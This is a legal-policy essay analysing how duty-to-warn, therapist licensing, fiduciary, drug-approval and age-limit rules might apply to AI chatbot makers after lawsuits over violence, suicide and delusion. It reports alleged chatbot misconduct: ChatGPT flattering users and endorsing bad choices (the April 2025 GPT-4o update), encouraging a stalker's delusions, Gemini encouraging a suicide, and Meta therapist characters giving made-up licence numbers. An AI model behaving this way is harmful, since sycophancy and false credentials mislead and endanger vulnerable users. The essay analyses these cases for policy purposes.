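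The serious threat is easier to establish if the plaintiffs are right about the investigators. A software flag alone is a weak basis for the duty, because nobody has yet judged whether the user is planning violence or writing fiction. Here employees read the conversations, whereas Joshi alleges that ChatGPT never passed Ikner's to a human reviewer. OpenAI will probably reply that the danger was not imminent in June 2025. *Tarasoff* didn't require imminence, and Poddar killed Tarasoff about two months after telling his psychologist he planned to. But Van Rootselaar's attack came eight months after the flag, and predictions of violence get less reliable over longer periods.

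Whether OpenAI could identify the victims depends on what the logs contain. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a boy in custody had threatened to kill an unnamed young child in the neighbourhood if he was released. The county sent him home to his mother, and within a day he killed a five-year-old. California's highest court held that the county had no duty to warn anyone, because he had threatened a whole neighbourhood and not an identifiable child. Unless Van Rootselaar named her school or her family, OpenAI can cite *Thompson* to argue that it had no duty to warn either.

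Other courts are less strict. In *Lipari v. Sears* (1980), a federal judge in Nebraska allowed a claim after a psychiatric patient fired a shotgun into a crowded nightclub, reasoning that the danger need only be foreseeable. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), a case from British Columbia, a man had told a psychiatrist that he planned to kill prostitutes in one part of Vancouver. Canada's Supreme Court treated the prostitutes in that area as an identifiable group and allowed the psychiatrist to disclose the plan, but it did not decide whether he had to disclose it. If OpenAI's request to move the cases succeeds, they could go to Canadian courts, which accept a group as identifiable but have not clearly imposed the duty.

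A stalking case in California fits this part of the rule much better. A woman suing as Jane Doe says that ChatGPT encouraged her former boyfriend's delusions and helped him write false clinical-style reports about her, which he sent to her family and clients (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026)). In their request for an emergency order, her lawyers say they had given OpenAI both people's names (*Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO 4.10.2026* (2026)). They also say that a criminal court had found the man incompetent and committed him to a mental health facility, but had just ordered his release because of a procedural failure. Once OpenAI had the names, it could hardly argue that it didn't know who was in danger.

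OpenAI can argue that the ban was reasonable protection, since closing an account takes away a tool that the user might misuse, which a therapist can't do. But a ban doesn't warn anyone, and it ends the conversations in which the company might have noticed the danger growing. Few courts would say that a therapist protected anyone by responding to a threat with a refusal to see the patient again. The families would have difficulty proving causation. Poddar's psychologist told the police about him, and they let him go. The families would have to show that the Mounted Police, if warned, would probably have stopped Van Rootselaar, perhaps by making sure she had no access to guns.

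### Counting the false alarms

A therapist has perhaps a few dozen patients and has met all of them. A company that has to pick out dangerous people among a billion users faces a different problem, even if its software were far more accurate than any that exists. The example below uses OpenAI's October 2025 estimate of users in crisis only to show scale, since most people with psychosis or mania never attack anybody.

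| Assumption, for one week | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 billion | Round number |
| Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 700,000 | OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% |
| Users preparing a serious attack | 100 | Invented |
| Share of those attackers the software flags | 90% | Invented |
| Share of all other users it flags | 0.01% | Invented |
| Share of flagged attackers that reviewers report to police | 80% | Invented |
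| Share of other flagged users that reviewers report | 1% | Invented |

The software flags 90 attackers and about 100,000 other people. If every flag went straight to the police, they would get about 1,100 false alarms for each attacker. Yet the detector is very selective. It wrongly flags only a seventh as many people as show possible signs of psychosis or mania, many of whom may write frightening things.

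Human reviewers would greatly reduce the number of false reports. At ten minutes a conversation, checking the flags would take about 420 full-time employees, which a large developer can afford. Each week they would report 72 attackers and 1,000 other people, so about one report in 15 would be correct. The system would still miss 28 attackers a week and produce 52,000 false reports a year.

The share of reports that would be correct depends heavily on the number of attackers, which nobody knows. It would be about 42 per cent with 1,000 attackers instead of 100, and under 1 per cent with ten.

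Police might welcome a list on which one name in 15 was a real attacker, but reporting the other 14 could send armed officers to the home of someone who is already paranoid. In the Washington Post's count of fatal police shootings in the United States, about one in five of the people killed showed signs of mental illness.

These numbers count against a duty to find every dangerous user. They are a much weaker defence for OpenAI in the Tumbler Ridge cases. By the plaintiffs' account, its software had already flagged the user, and trained people had read the conversations and found the threat credible, so the company was deciding about one person. Lior also calls the case relatively straightforward for this reason, but asks whether a company's reviewers can predict violence when even psychotherapists struggle to. In *Tarasoff*, professional standards determined what the therapist should have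 concluded. Reviewers at AI companies don't yet have comparable standards, so a court would have to rely on expert witnesses or on the company's own policies.

### What users will still say

Therapists objected to *Tarasoff* partly because they feared patients would stop confiding in them. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), Griffin Edwards compared homicide rates in American states that made the duty mandatory at different times, and estimated that these laws increased homicides by about 5 per cent, perhaps because patients hid their violent thoughts or therapists avoided dangerous patients. The estimate is hard to accept at face value, because people in therapy commit only a small share of homicides, but it is still a reason not to assume that a duty to report saves lives.

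Lior argues that a duty to report should be easier to impose on chatbot companies than on therapists, because a therapist who warns a victim breaks a much stronger promise of confidentiality. That difference is clear in law but smaller in what users expect. In September 2026 two users sued OpenAI for misleading them about privacy, alleging that outside contractors read millions of conversations, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. OpenAI also faces claims that it should have acted on what it read in users' conversations.

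OpenAI has asked for one part of a therapist's legal position, confidentiality. Altman wrote in September 2025 that conversations with AI deserve the same kind of protection as those with a doctor or lawyer, with an exception for threats to life. The Stored Communications Act, an American privacy statute that OpenAI cited in trying to keep the logs sealed, already allows such an exception. It lets a provider volunteer information to the authorities if the provider believes in good faith that someone may die or suffer serious injury. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, but even if it does, it would not have stopped OpenAI from reporting a real emergency.

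Users who feel watched can also switch to other AI tools. OpenAI says that after receiving several safety messages, Van Rootselaar complained about the new version of ChatGPT, said she would use other AI tools, and then cut her use of ChatGPT by over 90 per cent (IT之家). If so, stricter safeguards denied her some help but also left OpenAI with less information about her.

As with negligent entrustment, companies might also scan less to avoid learning of threats. Lior expects courts to reject such wilful blindness, but a legislature could deal with it more reliably. American law already requires online services to report child sexual abuse material once they know of it. It doesn't require them to search for it, though many do. A similar law for threats could require a report once a trained reviewer judges a threat credible, and could separately set a minimum level of review. Tim Marple, a former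 OpenAI investigator, told NPR that the problem with the present arrangement is that the people checking for danger are "the same people who make money from it".

Canada may legislate before any of these cases reaches a verdict. McLauchlan (2026) reports in *OpenAI sued by mother of Montréal woman who died by suicide* that a Canadian bill introduced in June 2026 would hold chatbot providers liable for harms.

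For users who threaten only themselves, calling the police is rarely the best option. Lior discusses *Gavalas v. Google*, in which a father says that the Gemini chatbot encouraged his son Jonathan to kill himself so that Jonathan and the chatbot could be together. Google's systems allegedly flagged the account 38 times in five weeks without anyone restricting it. Lior suggests asking adult users to name an emergency contact in advance. This would preserve more privacy than a police report because the user chooses who is told, but lonely people may have nobody to name.

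### Three state laws on AI therapy

Therapists also need a licence. In 2025 three American states applied the licensing analogy to AI in quite different ways.

| | Illinois | Nevada | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | Only licensed professionals may offer therapy, and they may not let AI conduct it | Companies may not supply AI built to provide mental health care, or claim that their AI can provide it | Mental health chatbots must identify themselves as AI and protect users' data |
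| Who must comply | Anyone offering therapy | AI companies, care providers and public schools | Suppliers of mental health chatbots |
| Maximum fine per violation | $10,000 | $15,000 | $2,500 |
| A general chatbot | Unclear | Probably outside, unless its maker presents it as care | Probably outside, unless a reasonable person would expect therapy from it |

Illinois comes closest to a ban on AI therapy. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act lets licensed therapists use AI for paperwork and, with the patient's consent, for some support such as transcribing sessions. They may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with patients, detect their emotions or make treatment decisions on its own. The Act makes no exception for software that has done well in a clinical trial or passed Food and Drug Administration review.

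Whether the Act covers ChatGPT depends on what counts as offering therapy. The definition includes services that diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental health, and a long conversation about grief might improve it. But the Act exempts self-help materials that don't purport to be therapy, and OpenAI doesn't sell ChatGPT as therapy. Nevada's wording is clearer. It applies to a system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional care if a person did it, so it probably doesn't cover a general chatbot that users treat as a therapist.

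The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that the makers of Ash, an app designed for mental health support, had stopped serving people in Illinois and were telling them that the state's law had left general chatbots free to cause harm. The argument serves the makers' interests, but it is a good one, because someone in Chicago can still tell ChatGPT everything they would have told Ash. A licensing law aimed at products marketed as therapy gives companies a reason to change the label, and the conversations that worry legislators mostly happen in products without that label.

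Utah allows these apps and regulates how companies run them. Companies generally may not sell users' health information or target advertisements at users based on what they type. A company that files a written safety policy and involves licensed therapists in developing the chatbot has a defence against some accusations of unlicensed practice. Utah's test also depends on what a reasonable person would believe the chatbot can do, not just on its label.

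A 2025 California law regulates companion chatbots without defining therapy. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services, and lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation. None of the three laws on therapy gives patients a comparable right to sue.

All these states regulate conversation, so their laws are open to free-speech challenges. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to treat professionals' speech as a separate category with less protection. Nevada's rule against passing software off as a therapist is the safest from challenge, because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial claims. Illinois's ban is more vulnerable, since it applies even when the user knows that no human is involved.

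### Suing over a missing licence

Plaintiffs have used older licensing laws too. The Raines argue, as part of their unfair business practices claim, that OpenAI practised psychology in California without a licence, because ChatGPT used clinical empathy and open-ended questions to change how Adam felt. In *Garcia*, one of the characters claimed to be a licensed therapist. In 2025 a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America asked federal and state regulators to investigate therapist characters on Character.AI and Meta's platforms for unlicensed practice. 404 Media had found that some of Meta's therapist characters gave users made-up licence numbers.

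Giving a false licence number is a straightforward deception, and the comparison with a therapist is fair because the character presented itself as one. The Raines' argument is more ambitious. Teachers, priests and friends also use empathy and open questions to change how people feel, and California doesn't license them as psychologists. A court that accepted the argument would need to explain why ChatGPT is different, and the most plausible reason would be that a company designed and sold the behaviour.

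Proving a violation may not be enough to win an injury case. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a woman became paralysed after treatment by a chiropractor who had no licence to practise medicine. New York's highest court held that the missing licence did not show that he had treated her carelessly, but that she could hold him to the standard of a qualified practitioner because he had offered to do a practitioner's work. New York's legislature later gave a missing licence more weight in medical cases, but the court's reasoning is still useful for chatbots. It would let a jury compare Character.AI's therapist with a competent human one, without treating everything the character wrote as negligent merely because no licensed person wrote it.

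### A duty of loyalty

A broader proposal would impose a therapist's duty of loyalty without requiring a licence. A fiduciary is someone the law requires to act in another person's interests, as a lawyer must for a client. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the Yale law professor Jack Balkin argued that some online companies should have similar duties to their users, who depend on them and reveal a great deal to them but can't see what the companies do with the information. He proposed duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty that would be weaker than a doctor's and would still let companies earn money from data. A year later, in *The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data*, he extended the idea to people who operate algorithms and AI.

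A duty of loyalty fits sycophancy better than most of the borrowed rules do. A company paid by subscription gains when users return to a flattering chatbot, as they were inclined to do in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. In a product liability case, a court asks whether a safer design existed, while under a duty of loyalty it would ask why the company chose the flattering one. In the earlier example of the man who thinks his neighbour is poisoning him, a loyal company could not train its chatbot to agree with him in order to keep him talking.

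His neighbour would gain much less, because fiduciary duties are owed to the client. A company loyal to the man might keep his secrets until some other rule, such as *Tarasoff*, required it to disclose them. Balkin recognized that outsiders need separate protection and compared the harm that algorithms do to them with pollution. That comparison suits the small, widespread effects of a credit-scoring system better than a single shooting. A duty of loyalty could help the Raines or Jonathan Gavalas's father, but would add little to the claims of the Tumbler Ridge students.

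Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized the proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that the directors of an ordinary American company already owe loyalty to its shareholders, and that a company that profits from holding people's attention can't serve both shareholders and users. They also feared that a vague promise of loyalty would distract legislators from stronger measures, such as breaking up dominant companies. Balkin replied in 2020 that a legal duty to users would limit what directors may do for shareholders, as other laws do. He is right that the law can impose such limits, since directors already may not poison a river to raise profits. But his reply doesn't resolve Khan and Pozen's doubt about incentives, because a judge can detect a poisoned river more easily than disloyalty in a chatbot's tone.

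The objection about shareholders is weaker for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose businesses are public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose, although users generally can't sue to enforce that balance. Congress has not adopted Balkin's idea. A 2018 bill by Senator Brian Schatz would have imposed duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality on online services, but it did not pass.

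A court would also have to decide what a user's interests are. A therapist and patient can agree on goals at the start and revise them during treatment. ChatGPT's users usually ask for an answer without stating any broader goal, and a lonely 17-year-old may want the opposite of what would help.

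## Drugs: approval, prescribers and dependence

Doctors and regulators have long dealt with people who want something that may harm them, and the rules cover products as well as professionals. An American drug company must show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. If the medicine needs a prescription, a doctor decides who gets it, and the company owes its warnings mainly to the doctor. The law also restricts substances that cause dependence, especially for minors. Someone who compares a chatbot to a drug may have any of these rules in mind, but approval, prescription and age limits solve different problems.

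### What a drug trial establishes

A drug company usually tests a new compound on a few dozen people to find a tolerable dose, then on a few hundred patients, and finally on several hundred or several thousand. In the last stage, researchers randomly assign patients to the drug or to a comparison such as a placebo. A good result shows that, on average, the compound at that dose improves a chosen outcome more than the comparison does in that kind of patient. The result applies to the tablets in a pharmacy because they contain the same compound in the same amount. A company that changes the molecule has a new drug and must run new trials.

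Trials can miss rare harms. If none of 3,000 participants suffers a particular injury, its true rate could still be about one in 1,000. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, when a longer trial found more heart attacks and strokes among people taking it.

Unlike a drug, a chatbot has no molecule or dose for researchers to hold constant. Two patients with the same diagnosis may use the same version and get entirely different replies, and either may talk to it for ten minutes or ten hours. Researchers can still test the whole system, including the model, the company's instructions and the safeguards, by measuring outcomes in a large group of patients. But the results hold only until the company changes the system.

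### The FDA's imaginary therapist

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, treats therapy software as a medical device. On 6 November 2025 its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, considered a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor prescribes to an adult with major depression who refuses therapy. The patient uses it alone at home (FDA, *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee*, 2025).

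The committee saw benefits, including earlier access to therapy for rural patients. It wanted a doctor to examine each patient first, partly to rule out physical causes, and to agree on a plan in case the symptoms got worse. It also wanted a label that explains the chatbot's purpose and limits, makes clear that it is not human and warns against overuse. Members were uneasy about trials that compare a chatbot with a waiting list. People on a waiting list get nothing, so such a trial can't separate the effect of the therapy from the effect of regular attention.

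Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth told the committee about the best-known trial, which tested Therabot, a chatbot his team had trained on material written by experts. In this randomized trial, symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders improved strongly among Therabot's users, but the comparison group was people on a waiting list. Staff also monitored every message and intervened when necessary, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). The trial therefore tested the chatbot together with its human monitors, and a company that sold the chatbot alone would be selling a product the trial had not tested.

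The committee thought the risk increased as doctors became less involved. Members would consider over-the-counter use only for people with mild, already diagnosed depression. They were more worried about a chatbot that diagnosed and treated depression by itself, and most worried about one that diagnosed and treated several conditions by itself. They wanted even stronger evidence for patients aged 21 and under.

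Michael Abrams of the advocacy group Public Citizen warned the committee that a company might use FDA authorization to shield itself from lawsuits by injured patients. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that approval through the FDA's strictest review for devices blocks most state-law claims over a device's design and warnings. An easier review, for devices similar to one already on the market, usually doesn't block those claims. In a drug case, *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court let a musician who had lost her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug sue over its warnings, even though the FDA had approved the label. An approval scheme for chatbots could therefore supplement lawsuits or replace them, depending on which of these rules its drafters copied.

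### Examining software like a doctor

By September 2026 the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices that use AI, but none that use generative AI, which composes text or images, according to MedTech Dive. In November the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, confirmed in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* that no chatbot was authorized for mental health care.

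The agency's main step since the committee met is an August 2026 discussion paper, which FDA (2026) linked to the Trump administration's aim of bringing AI medical products to market faster. Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the paper would rank software by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The FDA paper also discusses assessing generative AI partly as medicine assesses doctors, through exams, supervised practice and periodic re-evaluation. There are too many possible inputs to test each one, so a developer would show that a model is competent on standard cases and then confirm it in more realistic ones.

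The FDA, which regulates drugs and devices, is thus borrowing from professional licensing, as Illinois did when it restricted AI therapy. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. The web page for the FDA's paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* leaves open whether the agency would need new powers.

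Formal policy may be years away. The law firm Covington, in Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), notes that a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 led to an action plan in 2021 and to the main guidance only years later. The new paper drew hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

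Some patients can get unauthorized devices through a pilot programme described in the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*. Selected companies may supply a device alongside clinician-supervised treatment. They must report how patients do, and the FDA expects them to apply for authorization eventually. One participant, Limbic, is developing a product fairly close to the committee's imaginary one. It is an AI voice agent that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy to patients with significant depression or anxiety, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*.

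### An FDA for AI

The FDA's device rules don't cover ChatGPT, because they depend on what a product's maker intends it to do. Yet nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 reported asking a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to GAO. Proposals for an "FDA for AI" would close this gap by requiring approval for powerful systems whatever their purpose.

In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt argued for an agency that would regulate algorithms much as the FDA regulates drugs. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for safety reviews like the FDA's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an agency that would license the most capable models. By May 2025 Altman had changed his position, telling senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

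Requiring approval would shift the burden of proof from the injured to the company. The Raines must show, after Adam's death, that ChatGPT was defective, while a drug company must show that its drug's benefits outweigh its risks before anyone can buy it. The FDA can weigh benefits against risks because each application names the condition the drug is meant to treat. Patients accept side effects from a cancer drug that nobody would accept from a headache pill. But a general chatbot drafts letters, writes code and comforts the bereaved, so a regulator would have to choose a use before judging whether it was effective. An agency could instead test for particular dangers, such as encouraging suicide or helping to build a weapon, but that would be more like crash-testing a car than running a drug trial.

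The American government now checks some AI models before release, but not in the way the FDA checks drugs. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that a licensing system exists in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

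A drug company knows roughly what evidence the FDA wants and can challenge a refusal to approve its drug in court. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that, as of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its AI testing framework. Giving officials early access to a model may help them find dangers, but it doesn't require the developer to prove that the model is safe. A family suing over a death would also gain little from a government test without a published standard or result.

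### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A check before release can't cover changes the company makes later. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and endorse bad plans. In one widely shared exchange, a user said they had stopped taking their medication, and ChatGPT praised them for it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The update did well in standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

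If GPT-4o were a drug, the update would have been a new compound and OpenAI would have needed new trials. But developers update their models every few months, which is often less time than a trial takes. Strict approval would either freeze a model, holding back safety fixes as well as mistakes, or apply to a version that was no longer on sale. The FDA partly solves this problem for makers of medical devices by letting them get advance approval for changes they plan to make. That would not have covered GPT-4o's flattery, because OpenAI had not planned it.

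A company that builds a therapy chatbot on another developer's model also faces the risk that the developer will change the model. The FDA's discussion paper asks how device makers could detect such changes, Covington notes. The paper also suggests that developers could file confidential information about their models with the agency. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compares this to how the maker of a gel capsule can tell the FDA what the capsule contains without telling the drug company that uses it.

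Monitoring after release suits a changing product better than approval does. The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, though Lenz says it has been reluctant to do this in practice. A chatbot company can monitor its product much better than Merck could monitor Vioxx, because every conversation passes through the company's computers and it can test an update on a random half of its users.

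Suppose a company gives an update to 500 million people and keeps another 500 million on the old version. In the second group, 0.07 per cent show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which was OpenAI's estimate for ChatGPT users. If the update adds one case per 100,000 users, the company would count about 355,000 people in the first group and 350,000 in the second. Chance alone would rarely produce even half that difference, so the company could detect an effect that a trial of 3,000 people would almost certainly miss.

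The company would have to look for the harm, though. OpenAI's trial of the April update measured whether users liked it, and people tend to like flattery. Monitoring that relies on complaints, as drug monitoring partly does, would miss much of the damage because users are unlikely to complain about flattery they enjoy. Patients in a drug trial agree to take part, whereas chatbot users rarely know they are testing an update. A regulator could specify what the company must measure and require it to report the results. Those reports would also be useful evidence in failure-to-warn claims.

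### The doctor in between

*Sterling Drug v. Cornish* (1966) concerned damage to a patient's eyesight from the drug chloroquine. The federal appeals court that decided it called the doctor a "learned intermediary" between the manufacturer and the patient. Under the learned intermediary rule, named after that phrase, a manufacturer that adequately warns the doctor generally has no duty to warn the patient. The doctor knows the patient's history, understands technical warnings and decides whether to prescribe, while the manufacturer has no practical way to advise each patient.

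Courts have made exceptions where the doctor plays a smaller part. In *Davis v. Wyeth* (1968), a man developed polio after getting a vaccine at a mass clinic where no doctor had weighed his risk. The court held that the manufacturer had to ensure warnings reached people like him. In *MacDonald v. Ortho* (1985), Massachusetts's highest court required direct warnings for birth-control pills, partly because women take an active part in choosing them and may see the doctor only once a year. In *Perez v. Wyeth* (1999), New Jersey's highest court refused to apply the rule where the manufacturer had advertised a contraceptive directly to women.

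The RISE Act (S. 2081), which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would extend the idea to AI. It would protect a developer from civil suits over errors its system makes when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish and update information about the system's testing, its limitations and the instructions that govern its behaviour. A developer that acted recklessly or fraudulently would lose the protection. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse in January 2027, the month Lummis leaves the Senate.

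The RISE Act would protect AI developers more than the rule for drugs protects drugmakers. A drugmaker that warns doctors properly can still be liable for a contaminated batch, and the FDA reviews its warnings. Under the bill, disclosure would protect a developer from most claims over its system's errors, and no regulator would have to approve what it disclosed.

The bill also assumes that professionals can catch a system's mistakes. Tom Maddox, a member of the FDA's committee, argued that reminders alone can't overcome people's tendency to trust automated output. Doctors can order regular eye tests if they know that a drug may damage eyesight, but they can't work out which of a model's answers to distrust from knowing that it is right 97 per cent of the time.

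Lummis's supporters can reply that professionals choose their tools, carry insurance and can refuse to use a system whose developer discloses too little. That is reasonable for a large hospital, which can test a system and bargain over the contract, but less convincing for a doctor working alone. Andrew Trister of the health technology company Verily told the FDA's committee that deployers, rather than developers, typically bear the liability already. He suggested indemnities, which are agreements to cover another company's losses, but the RISE Act would give developers less reason to offer them.

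### Salt, bromide and no doctor

The RISE Act would not cover someone who asks a chatbot for advice directly, and the reasons for the learned-intermediary rule do not apply to that person. Audrey Eichenberger and two colleagues (2025), in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, describe a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. He said that he had consulted ChatGPT and then spent three months replacing table salt with sodium bromide bought online. He went to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, became psychotic and stayed for three weeks. The doctors never saw his conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide, without a specific health warning or a question about why they wanted to know.

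A doctor who got that answer would probably have recognized that bromide is unsafe to eat. The man had no doctor to check the answer, and a warning in OpenAI's technical documents would never have reached him. Unlike a drugmaker, OpenAI was communicating with him directly, so it could not say that it had no practical way to warn him. Here responsiveness strengthens the case for liability, because a chatbot, unlike a printed leaflet, can ask what the bromide is for and warn about that use.

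The virtual clinic Legion Health plans a pilot in Utah in which AI would renew some psychiatric prescriptions for stable patients (Constantin, 2026, *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah*). If a patient sued the drug's manufacturer over such a renewal, the court might have to decide whether software can take the doctor's place as the learned intermediary. If it can't, the manufacturer might owe the patient a direct warning.

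### The states sue

State attorneys general are borrowing from lawsuits over tobacco, opioids and social media. Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, in June 2026. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in those eight complaints, which the same outside lawyers had worked on. The eight states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust and then abused that trust (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026), and they accuse it of fostering emotional dependence (The News International, *OpenAI sued by eight states over ChatGPT youth safety*, 2026).

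Texas sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 23 October, alleging that ChatGPT is addictive to children (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). The petition has one count of deceptive trade practices and another under a state law on children's online safety (Bot Mutiny, *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT*, 2026). The state wants a ban on ChatGPT for minors, $10,000 per violation and independent safety reviews (WBAP, *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims*, 2026). The attorney general, Ken Paxton, was then running for the U.S. Senate with the backing of Elon Musk, whose AI company competes with OpenAI (Klibanoff, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, 2026).

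OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT, and in August it introduced a version for teenagers. The watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of that version's protections don't work as intended, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The same article says states expect suits like the one against OpenAI to pay off because Meta agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement, which ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and resolved claims by nearly every state.

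In a deception case, addictiveness matters because the company allegedly hid it. A federal judge found in 2006 that cigarette companies had publicly denied for decades that smoking was addictive while designing cigarettes to keep smokers addicted. The states would have a similarly strong case if OpenAI's internal documents showed that the company knew a feature made users dependent and told the public otherwise.

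States also widely used a more ambitious theory, public nuisance, against opioid companies. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right everyone shares, such as clean air or a passable road. A state can ask for money to deal with a widespread problem without proving what caused each person's injury. An Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million on this theory, but the state's highest court reversed the decision in 2021, holding that nuisance law did not extend to making, marketing and selling prescription opioids. Applying the theory to ChatGPT is at least as difficult. Thousands of separate delusions don't obviously amount to interference with a shared right, although a state could point to what it spends on emergency care and policing.

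### Testing the word "addiction"

The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual lists eleven signs of a substance use disorder, including craving, withdrawal symptoms, needing more for the same effect and failed attempts to cut down. Gambling disorder is the only addictive disorder in the manual that does not involve a substance. The manual lists internet gaming as a condition for further study and has no diagnosis for chatbot use.

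Some users' experiences resemble these signs. Sewell Setzer wrote that he couldn't go a day without the Daenerys character. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested so strongly that the company restored the older model for paying customers within days. But attachment is not necessarily a disorder, and people also mourn cancelled television series. Heavier users in the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI trial ended up more dependent, but they had chosen how long to talk, so the extra use may not have caused the dependence. In therapy, some attachment is desirable. Jacobson told the FDA's committee that a therapeutic bond is expected with a mental health tool, and that a good design directs it towards treatment instead of companionship.

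Economists can test for overuse without a diagnosis. In *Digital Addiction*, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song (2022) paid people to spend less time on social media and gave some a tool to limit their use. People still used their phones less after the payments stopped, which suggests habit, and many chose to set limits, which suggests they had been using social media more than they wanted to. *Digital Addiction* attributes 31 per cent of social media use to problems of self-control. A similar experiment could compare a flattering chatbot with a plainer one to test whether flattery makes people use a chatbot more than they want to, and the result would be more useful for a design-defect claim than a psychiatric label.

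Plaintiffs can win without such a label, since the jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta* decided whether the companies had been negligent. The comparison with drugs may also draw attention away from the worst allegations. Nicotine keeps people smoking whatever they are thinking about, but the deaths and delusions in the ChatGPT suits allegedly came from what the chatbot wrote, and a single dangerous conversation can hurt someone who has no habit.

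### Age limits on conversation

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, regulates how companion chatbots treat minors. The GUARD Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would bar minors from using them.

| | SB 243 | GUARD Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbots for minors | Allowed, with a reminder to take a break at least every three hours and measures against sexual content | Banned |
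| Age checks | Not required; the special duties apply when the operator knows a user is a minor | Required for every user |
| Saying that it is AI | To known minors, and to anyone who might reasonably be misled | At the start of a conversation and every 30 minutes |
| Who can sue | Injured users | Federal and state attorneys general |
| Remedy | A court order, and actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Penalties of up to $100,000 per violation |
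| Status | In force | Not enacted |

The GUARD Act, a federal bill, treats companion chatbots much as American law treats cigarettes, with a minimum age and a duty to check it. California's SB 243 is closer to a warning label. The GUARD Act would have required Character.AI to turn Sewell away, while SB 243 could have let the company keep him as a user while reminding him to take breaks, and he might have ignored the reminders. But SB 243 would have given his family a right to sue, whereas the GUARD Act would leave enforcement to officials.

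An age limit is harder to defend for chatbots than for cigarettes because it restricts access to ideas. A 16-year-old who can't use ChatGPT loses a place to ask about contraception, a violent parent or a history essay, so the ban that Texas wants would limit what teenagers can read and say. OpenAI could cite *Brown*, the decision on violent video games, against such a ban. Age checks also burden adults, who would have to prove their age, and perhaps their identity, to a company that stores their private questions. The Supreme Court accepted that burden in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, but only for sexual material.

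The GUARD Act's supporters can answer that it targets simulated relationships and leaves teenagers free to look up any idea elsewhere. But the bill's definition covers systems designed to simulate friendship or emotional closeness, and a general chatbot can do that when a user asks, so a cautious company might exclude teenagers from everything. A limit on hours or late-night notifications would be easier to defend in court because it applies regardless of what the conversation is about, but it would do little to protect a teenager whose most dangerous conversation is short.

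## Employees, animals and explosives: AI agents that act on their own

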